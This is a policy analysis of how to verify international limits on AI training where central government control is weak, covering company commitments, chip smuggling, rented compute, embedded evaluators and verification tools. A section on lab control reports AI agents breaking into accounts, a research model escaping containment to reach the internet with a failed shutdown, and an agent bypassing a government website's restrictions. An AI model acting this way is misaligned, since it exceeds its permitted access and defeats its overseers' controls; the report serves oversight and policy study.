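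The coal and pollution evidence applies best to a commitment that covers ordinary data centres, such as a register of all AI chips. These data centres are numerous, local governments often have a financial stake in them, and the central government would depend heavily on local reports. An indebted operator with idle chips has little reason to question a new customer closely. The poor quality of many idle chips limits the danger, but these chips could still run a model that someone else has trained.

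Beijing may be gaining a way to monitor data centres without relying on local reports. It is linking them into a national network so that customers can rent spare capacity anywhere. *Beware the computing bubble* reports that about 70 per cent of AI computing resources are already connected, and China Daily reports that the network's central platform has collected billions of monitoring records. These records could serve the same purpose as automatic air monitors did for pollution, provided that operators connect all their machines. But the network could also eventually let a customer combine chips from several centres, each too small to attract an inspection. Slow connections and incompatible chips still make that difficult for a large training run.

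## How well AI companies have kept commitments and obeyed controls

The closest evidence of how AI companies would respond to international limits comes from their record on voluntary promises and national controls, especially US restrictions on chip exports.

### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company tested its models for severe risks and what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not sufficiently reduce the risks. The companies set their own risk limits, and the commitments appointed nobody to check whether a model exceeded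 them.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. Two more, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the commitments would be of limited use without them.

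In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance that belongs to CAICT, a state research institute, organized the signing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* summarizes the promises as setting up safety teams, testing models rigorously, protecting data and infrastructure, being more open, and doing safety research. The Carnegie Endowment found them very similar to promises companies had made elsewhere. But AGORA's summary doesn't include the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a point at which a company must hold back a dangerous model.

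### What the companies did afterwards

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All 12 had signed in Seoul or joined later.

| Home of company | Signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
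| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 3 |

Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. Google had one when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but it did not publish a report on the model's safety tests until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. The commitments required openness but set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could find support in them.

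*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined an older set of promises, which American companies began making to President Biden in 2023. The researchers turned each promise into a list of actions and gave 16 companies points for the actions they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Six companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, each scored at least 60 per cent.

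The scores are lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so some may have protected their weights well and still scored zero. The study measures what outsiders can confirm, which may matter as much to another government as what the companies did. Its main criticism is that the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

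The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has experts grade companies' safety practices more broadly. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI, both well-funded American companies, did no better than the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, so nationality is at most part of the explanation. The experts graded no European lab.

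AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy". It also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly expanded round of the Chinese commitments that July. This absence may matter less than it appears. Critics reply that the July document was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had the chance to sign. They add that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round, though these disclosures are self-reported.

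Legal duties are now replacing some of these promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Mistral, the only European signatory in Seoul, has signed the EU code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. No government has yet completed an enforcement case against a lab under these rules, so it is too early to say whether companies obey them better than they kept their promises.

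### Chips that reached China anyway

Export controls on chips are a longer-running test of what a strong state can make companies do. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The chips are valuable, a handful of companies design them, and Washington has treated the controls as a matter of national security, but many chips have still reached China.

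In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025. They also alleged that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance staff. Singapore has separately charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million.

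Court cases cover only the shipments that investigators found. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated the total for 2024 from press reports, interviews and market information. They thought smugglers had likely brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts believe Nvidia legally sold China about a million units of a weaker chip that year.

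That range is wide enough to matter for an AI agreement. At typical training speeds, 10,000 modern chips would need more than nine months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, while 140,000 would need three weeks. But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and nobody has shown that any single lab collected enough of them for such a run.

One large failure of US export controls involved chip parts rather than smuggled finished chips. In 2024 a Canadian research company took apart an AI processor made by Huawei, which was under US sanctions, and found a part manufactured by TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC had made it for another customer, apparently without knowing where it would go. The think tank CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such parts. American rules covered TSMC because it uses American technology, but it could comply only as far as it knew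 whom its customers were supplying.

Some violations involve well-known American companies selling directly. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence. The Commerce Department put the penalty at more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales. If the penalty is twice the gain, breaking the rule is still profitable on average when the chance of paying is below 50 per cent. The chance of detection in South-East Asia was probably much lower, since Grunewald and Fist found that the department had a single export control officer for that region and Australasia.

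The evidence reflects changes in American policy as well as American capacity. On the day the Justice Department disclosed the smuggling network, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the same chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Exporters and foreign officials could reasonably doubt how much the rule still mattered to Washington.

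Servers change hands many times and pass through several countries, so the smuggling record is better evidence of how well a register of all AI chips would work than of how well a cap on training runs would. A state could likewise lose track of registered chips whenever their owners resell them.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can also use restricted chips without importing any. For years American rules governed where chips went but mostly left their owners free to rent them out, so a data centre in Malaysia could legally serve a Chinese customer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives, and used the data on them to train models on about 300 rented servers. The *Financial Times* later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in South-East Asian data centres.

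Nobody has a reliable figure for how much processing power Chinese labs rent this way. Press reports show that the practice is established at the largest companies, but a data centre's owner has no reason to publish its customers' names, and one building can serve dozens of customers. The restrictions that the US government announced in November 2026 cover these rentals. To enforce them, the government will need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

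Under an agreement that limited training runs, Beijing could order its labs to declare the computing capacity they rent, but it could not send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia could inspect the data centre but might not be a party to the agreement. American and European governments would have the same problem, because their labs also rent capacity abroad.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

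The US government has been more effective when dealing with one company about one product. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, the company withdrew both until 1 July.

The government had no licensing law for AI models. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *Lawfare*, a legal publication, concluded in October that this was in practice a licensing system.

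The withdrawal is strong evidence that the US government can quickly stop a lab from selling a model, but weaker evidence that it can stop a lab from training one. Anyone with an account could see whether the two models were still on sale, while only people inside a lab can easily see what it is training. Export law also concerns foreigners' access to technology, so it is an awkward basis for limiting what an American company does with its own chips in the US. The government would probably want a new law for that.

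A lab can also challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued in March 2026 after the Defense Department labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. A similar suit might overturn a training cap that rested on a strained reading of an old statute, and other parties to an international agreement would have to wait for the ruling.

### Beijing's hold over its labs

China's government has more ways to pressure companies, which have less chance of contesting that pressure. Its filing system for public AI services "resembles a licensing regime", according to *AI Safety in China*, and had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. A lab that displeased the regulator could lose permission to serve the public.

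The state also owns small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Communist Party rules call for a Party organization in any company with at least three Party members. These organizations seldom run private businesses, but they help officials communicate with managers and learn about the company.

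China's government can act without publishing a rule. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported. Several of the companies had been preparing to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

Companies sometimes ignore hints from regulators. Chinese regulators urged the ride-hailing company Didi to postpone its New York listing, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021. Within a week, regulators ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it 8 billion yuan. Didi misjudged how serious the officials were, which is easy to do when an instruction is informal. Its punishment gave other companies much less reason to take the same risk.

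So either government could probably stop a training run that it knew about and wanted to stop. The Chinese government could do it with a telephone call, while the US government might have to go through a legal argument first. But neither government can use these powers to find out that a run has begun. China's internet regulator sees a model when a company applies to offer it to the public, and a Party committee knows what managers and staff choose to tell it.

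### When a lab does not control its own model

Managers may not know what is happening in their own company either. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into accounts during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping one kind of training on its forthcoming models for two weeks, separating risky work from the internet and extending its automatic monitoring. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

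On 20 September an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

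OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The episode resembles an implementation gap inside a single company. The leadership had adopted a rule and the technical staff had built a system to carry it out, but the system did not work when they needed it.

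OpenAI deserves some credit because it detected the problem, stopped the run and published an account. A lab with weaker monitoring might have found nothing to report. Good monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimated that its system used about 20 per cent as much processing power as the model activity it monitored. A lab facing close competition could be tempted to save money by monitoring less, which would also leave it with fewer incidents to disclose.

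Authorities can learn of an incident months after it happens. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and officials there heard about it in September. Labs can report only the incidents they notice, even under New York's 72-hour reporting rule.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out stricter controls. Training now runs without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development* (2026). If the system works as described, it would have ended September's run almost at once, but the only evidence outsiders have that it works this way is OpenAI's own account.

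September's failure suggests that a lab could breach an international agreement without anyone there intending to. A company could fully support a rule against connecting certain models to the internet and still break it because of a software fault. That would put the state in breach of an obligation of result, but if the agreement required only due diligence, other governments would want to know how often the lab had tested its shutdown system.

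### Assessors inside the labs

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

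A METR report in November showed how much that exception can cover. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees spent more than eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

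Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence it had but cannot check most of its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because the evidence concerned the speed of its research, and a government in the same position would probably give the same explanation.

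A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask these organizations to delay publication as well as to redact confidential information, and the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests |
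| Period | Over eleven weeks for the November report | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Material the company can keep out of a report | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three can tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The report may therefore leave out a serious problem that an employee reveals, but a careful reader might notice the refusal.

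Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-level". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, which avoids one weakness of the Gujarat audits, in which plants paid their auditors. But OpenAI still chooses its assessors and can decline to invite them back.

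The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. The model that reached the internet in September was an internal research model, and a lab's most capable models are often unreleased. An assessor could find the same fault again and be unable to describe it publicly.

The programme also tests whether OpenAI keeps its promises. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise, even if they satisfy a weaker one that OpenAI made at the White House. Safety researchers made much the same argument in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with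 broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep Altman's promise, but late.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which can also hear complaints about access, is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Under the published terms, no government receives the complete findings, so even American officials might have to rely on the redacted version.

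## How AI verification methods work when central control is weak

Most detailed proposals for verifying an AI agreement assume that a well-funded state may be trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on hiding a breach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the same two countries lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

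At a declared data centre with monitoring equipment in place, a verification scheme that can catch a state can also catch a province or a company. A company has only some of a state's options for evading detection, since a state could also order a chip factory to build in a hidden weakness. But somebody has to declare the data centre, install the equipment and admit the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart's methods need the monitored party to take part, though not to be honest. In a decentralized state, the central government may take part willingly while a county with an unregistered data centre does not.

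Assuming a powerful opponent also makes some technology look less ready than it is against a local one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips designed only for *inference* (running a finished model to answer users). A state's engineers could probably find ways to train models on such chips, but the chips could still be very useful for domestic regulation, because companies are less capable than states, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers. Other governments cannot rely on these differences, because they do not know in advance whether a company or the state behind it will commit a breach.

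### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a lab used its declared chips as it said, that this use obeyed the rules, that nobody used the declared data centres for other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A violator will choose the task at which inspectors are worst, so

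chance of detection ≈ the lowest chance of detection among the four tasks.

Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared data centres and 10 per cent at undeclared ones. A government that can use either could choose an undeclared one and face a 10 per cent chance of detection, while a company whose only data centre is declared would face a 90 per cent chance. Weak central control harms the fourth task most, because local governments know of sites that the central government does not.

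Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle accomplish all four tasks. Shih and colleagues use three broader categories, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which correspond loosely to people, cryptography and hardware. They consider the three complementary and note that the methods vary in maturity.

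### Direct and indirect verification

In *direct verification*, a state or an international body checks the facility itself. In *indirect verification*, a national regulator checks the facility, and other states check the regulator. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check indirectly. An international body can judge whether a country has written the agreed standards into its own law, as happens in civil aviation and shipping, or states can send experts to inspect one another's compliance. Harack and colleagues leave the choice between direct and indirect verification open, but they expect the state doing the checking to prefer direct verification, which gives more reliable information, and the state under inspection to prefer indirect verification, which protects its secrets.

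Decentralization strengthens the case for direct verification, because a national regulator may depend on local reports. Suppose a county office notices 70 per cent of violations and reports 60 per cent of those to the national regulator, which tells other governments about 90 per cent of what it hears. The other governments would learn of about 38 per cent of violations (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). A foreign team at the data centre would not rely on any of these three steps. Even if the national regulator visits sites itself, its total may be inaccurate, as with China's HFC-23 figures.

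The strongest objection to direct verification is that a rival government's inspectors might steal a lab's model weights and algorithms, which are its most valuable property. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that competition between the United States and China makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and security. Sovereignty is another obstacle. A central government that can barely get its own officials into a provincial data centre will find it harder to send foreign inspectors there, and a federal government may have no legal power to send them.

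Indirect verification avoids much of this, but it requires a national regulator that knows what labs are doing. In the EU, the European Commission fills this role for general-purpose models. In the United States, states hold much of the relevant authority, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its frontier AI law will have consequences around the world. A foreign government might have to judge a state office in Sacramento that has no duty to answer to it. China's internet regulator does not examine training that never leads to a public service. All three jurisdictions rely partly on developers' own reports, which cannot replace outside oversight, according to the UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025).

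Cryptography could reduce the conflict between reliability and secrecy. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which a lab's computers produce a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that ties the lab to a particular set of data without revealing it. The lab later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The computers there confirm that the data match the string, run the other side's secret tests and release only the results. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise argues that records of what a model did need not be held by the developer alone. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025, however, that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computations but probably could after five years of serious effort.

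Until then, a mix of foreign and national inspection seems best. Foreign inspectors could check the few largest data centres, where the stakes justify the political difficulty. National regulators could check the many smaller ones, provided that foreign teams repeat a random share of their visits, much as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat.

### Chip registers

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners report purchases and sales to a central authority, which updates the register. Inspectors count a random sample of chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought states could set up such a register within a year, though millions of chips were already in use and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

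The register is most reliable when it starts at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could obtain the production figures without asking any province. They could then calculate

missing chips = chips delivered to the country − chips scrapped or exported − chips registered.

If recorded deliveries far exceeded the number of chips owners reported, the central government and foreign governments would know that some owners had not reported theirs, but not where the missing chips were. A county can protect a local operator by not forwarding its form, and chips are easy to resell. Smuggled chips would not appear in the delivery records, so the records could match the owners' reports even while a smuggler's customers trained a large model.

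### Security features inside chips

Chip makers can build in features that help show how an owner uses a chip. With *secure boot*, a chip runs only approved basic software, which can keep a record of the chip's work. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Nvidia and Huawei have produced or announced versions of it, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current ones.

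A chip can also help prove its location by replying to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If a reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location, but the method is better at showing that a chip has left the country than at finding the county it is in. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions were two to four years away.

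A regulator could also issue licences that let each chip run for a fixed period or amount of computing, and renew them only if the owner showed that it was following the rules. This would particularly suit a weak central government, because the chips of an owner who ignored the authorities would stop working, whereas under an ordinary register the owner could carry on as before. The advantage would largely disappear if the central government left renewals to the provinces, as Beijing did with coal permits in 2014.

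The main gap is old hardware. New features reach only new chips, which take years to make up most of a country's stock. Many local data centres in China bought chips from lesser brands, which would probably be among the last to get such features.

### Devices attached to chips and networks

Engineers could add separate devices to existing data centres much sooner. A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the lab declared. Sensors can measure how much power the chips draw. Harack and colleagues thought states might design and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work, since they do not need the most advanced chip technology. Scher and Thiergart discuss a sturdier version, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that it would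 take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

By mid-2026 engineers were testing the simpler devices on small numbers of machines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the company's own pilot of network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing has installed monitoring equipment on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes the trial more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

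Inspectors could use these devices for *compute accounting*. They would add up the chip-hours a data centre had available, subtract the hours they had verified, and check whether enough remained for a forbidden training run. A site with 5,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if inspectors can verify 90 per cent, 360,000 remain. That is far too few for a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which needs about 69 million chip-hours on modern chips at typical training speeds. But 200 such sites would have 72 million unverified chip-hours, enough for one such run a month if somebody could combine them without loss.

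A simpler measure would make it much harder to combine sites for training. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into pods of, say, 128 and limiting the data that can pass in or out of each pod. The connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the large updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and install cameras, but they would not need to see any code. The limit would have little effect on an operator serving a text chatbot, though it might be too strict for one producing images or video.

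All these devices require repeated physical access to every site. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector may have to watch each repair to ensure nobody bypasses the equipment. A central government with firm control over a few big operators could arrange this, but it would be much harder in hundreds of buildings where the local authority is the landlord or a part-owner.

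### Satellites and power use

States can use satellite monitoring immediately and without anyone's cooperation. It works best for large sites, whose buildings and power lines show up in photographs. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find undeclared data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

Smaller data centres are much easier to hide. One with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, which suggests that many ordinary buildings could conceal a cluster of that size. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, with satellites as a supplement.

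Electricity records are more useful than photographs for small sites because they show which buildings have large connections. Getting them also depends on local cooperation, since in a decentralized state the grid company may belong to the province or answer to a state regulator. If the central government could get these records directly, it would have a list of likely sites that did not depend on the officials who issued the permits.

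### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors count the chips, check their serial numbers against the register and install cameras so that nobody can move chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought states could begin within a year. Inspection is limited by access, because the central government has to get inspectors into each site, and announcing visits through local officials gives the site time to prepare. Inspectors also learn little from counting chips about what the site does with them, so they need logs or monitoring devices as well.

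Lab staff may know things that no device records. Under a whistleblower scheme, an engineer could report a breach through a secure channel and receive protection, including asylum if necessary. International inspectors could also interview staff, preferably in a neutral country, and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and note that states have used them before. But how well they work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal or convincing those people are.

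Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large secret projects than small local ones. A state project to train a frontier model would involve hundreds of people, while a small data centre may have a few dozen staff, most of whom do not know what its customers are computing. But a county government has less power than a state to intimidate witnesses, and an employee who would never talk to foreigners might report a local breach to the national regulator. The reporting channel would have to bypass local officials, and the hotlines of China's central inspection teams did not.

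Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without anyone's permission, and they may discover a local project before the central government does. Other countries would find this evidence hard to check, since agencies seldom reveal how they obtained it.

### Ten large data centres and 200 small ones

Suppose a country has 10 large data centres with 100,000 chips each and 200 smaller ones with 5,000 each, so each group holds a million chips. The central government licenses the large sites. Counties issue permits for the small ones and have told the central government about 150 of the 200.

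Suppose also that inspectors have installed monitoring devices at all the large sites and at 60 small ones. New chips with secure features make up 40 per cent of the stock at large sites and 10 per cent at small ones. Each year inspectors visit every large site and 20 of the small ones on the list.

| Method | Large sites | Small sites | Share of all chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | All 10 | 150 | 87.5% |
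| Features inside chips | 40% of chips | 10% of chips | 25% |
| Attached devices | All 10 | 60 | 65% |
| Satellites | All 10 | None reliably | 50% |
| Inspection, in one year | All 10 | 20 | 55% |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible at any site | Possible at any site | Unknown |

The percentages measure the share of chips each method covers, not how much inspectors learn from it. Satellites cover half the chips but show only that a building exists. The attached devices cover 65 per cent and show much more about what the chips are doing.

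The 50 unlisted sites hold 250,000 chips, which could reach California's threshold in about two weeks, even if spreading the work across the sites made it 30 per cent slower. Factory records would show that 250,000 chips were missing, unless the figures for scrapped and exported chips were very poor. But if those figures could be wrong by 100,000, the records could not reveal 20 unlisted sites, which would have enough chips to reach the threshold in about 38 days.

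Suppose instead that a company rents 20 small sites that are on the list, all without monitoring devices, and trains a model across them for 38 days. At 20 random visits a year, inspectors would visit about two of the 150 listed sites during that time, with about a 25 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the company's. If each site had to keep reliable logs for a year, a visit after the training ended could reveal it just as well, and the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. Requiring logs would therefore help more than doubling the number of inspectors would. It would not help at sites that the counties had not reported, because inspectors choose sites at random from the list.

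Indirect verification also misses data centres that the national regulator doesn't know about. A foreign team could audit the regulator's files on all 160 known data centres, find them all in order, and not learn that another 50 exist.

### Proposals for dealing with local non-compliance

An international body could observe local enforcement while supplying provincial and county offices with equipment, training and standard procedures. The idea is diplomatically attractive because countries would not have to write distrust of any country's local officials into the treaty. But a host government that suspected the helpers of spying would send them to its best offices. Training also helps only officials who lack skill, and the Chinese officials who cleaned up rivers only upstream of the monitors already knew how to enforce the rules.

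Other proposals would strengthen central supervision. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators with considerable independence from politicians. China's political system leaves little room for such regulators, so a treaty might instead require technical competence and records that outsiders can check. Beijing could station national inspectors at large sites, as it does at nuclear plants, and order the Communist Party committees inside companies to report breaches.

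This would help against a disobedient province but not against a central government that had decided to cheat. It might even help that government hide a breach, since fewer independent officials would know about it. Sulphur dioxide pollution returned after China's inspection teams left, which suggests that temporary campaigns are a poor substitute for permanent staff. In a federation where the central government cannot give orders to state officials, such as the United States, it would also have to hire its own inspectors.

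A country could also reduce the number of places that need checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or other support for owners of small numbers of chips who move them into large data centres. Universities and small companies would still own their chips. In the example above, moving the chips from 100 small sites into five new large ones, all with monitoring devices, would raise the share of chips these devices cover from 65 to at least 75 per cent. Counties would resist losing sites that they had paid to attract, although those with idle chips might accept compensation.

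The easiest option is to exempt small data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of chips and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Harack and colleagues more cautiously assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss, in which case the rules must cover those sites too.

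An exemption would also become riskier over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that pace, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 5,000 chips less than three years from now, and any of the 200 small data centres could train it alone.

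## Telling a weak government from a complicit one, and responding

Suppose inspectors find a forbidden training run at a data centre that a county never registered. The operator has broken the agreement, but the other parties still have to judge the central government's role. It may have ordered the run, knowingly allowed it, or learned of it only from the inspectors. A government that ordered or knowingly allowed the run is *complicit*, and giving it money for more inspectors would be pointless, though the same money might help a government that did not know.

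### Signs of complicity

The size and cost of a breach are usually the easiest evidence to obtain. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) treats the radar as the exception among many charges of Soviet cheating, most of them debatable. No provincial official could have built it, whereas a foam workshop could use illegal CFC-11 without Beijing's money or permission. A training run on 100,000 chips is closer to the radar, and one on 5,000 rented chips is closer to the workshop. Size is weaker evidence in China than it might be elsewhere, because some counties and cities there are building very large data centres.

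Investigators can also look for resources that only the central government could have supplied. Chips from a national stockpile or a loan that a ministry approved would be strong evidence that somebody in the capital knew. State ownership alone is weaker evidence, because state-owned firms can also evade central oversight. After Beijing's inspectors left, pollution returned fastest around state-owned power plants.

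Earlier warnings matter because a government that received them can't claim it didn't know. Beijing began a national inspection campaign soon after scientists reported the CFC-11 emissions, but the HFC-23 discrepancy has persisted despite several scientific reports. This is some evidence that the government tolerates the emissions, though it may have believed its own experts' figures. States that want to rely on a warning later should give it in writing, to a named official.

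A government with nothing to hide has good reason to let inspectors in before anyone can move the chips or wipe the logs, but a delay can be innocent. American officials, for example, may need a search warrant if an owner refuses entry. It is therefore fairer to judge a delay against the time the country's own regulator would take to enter the same building.

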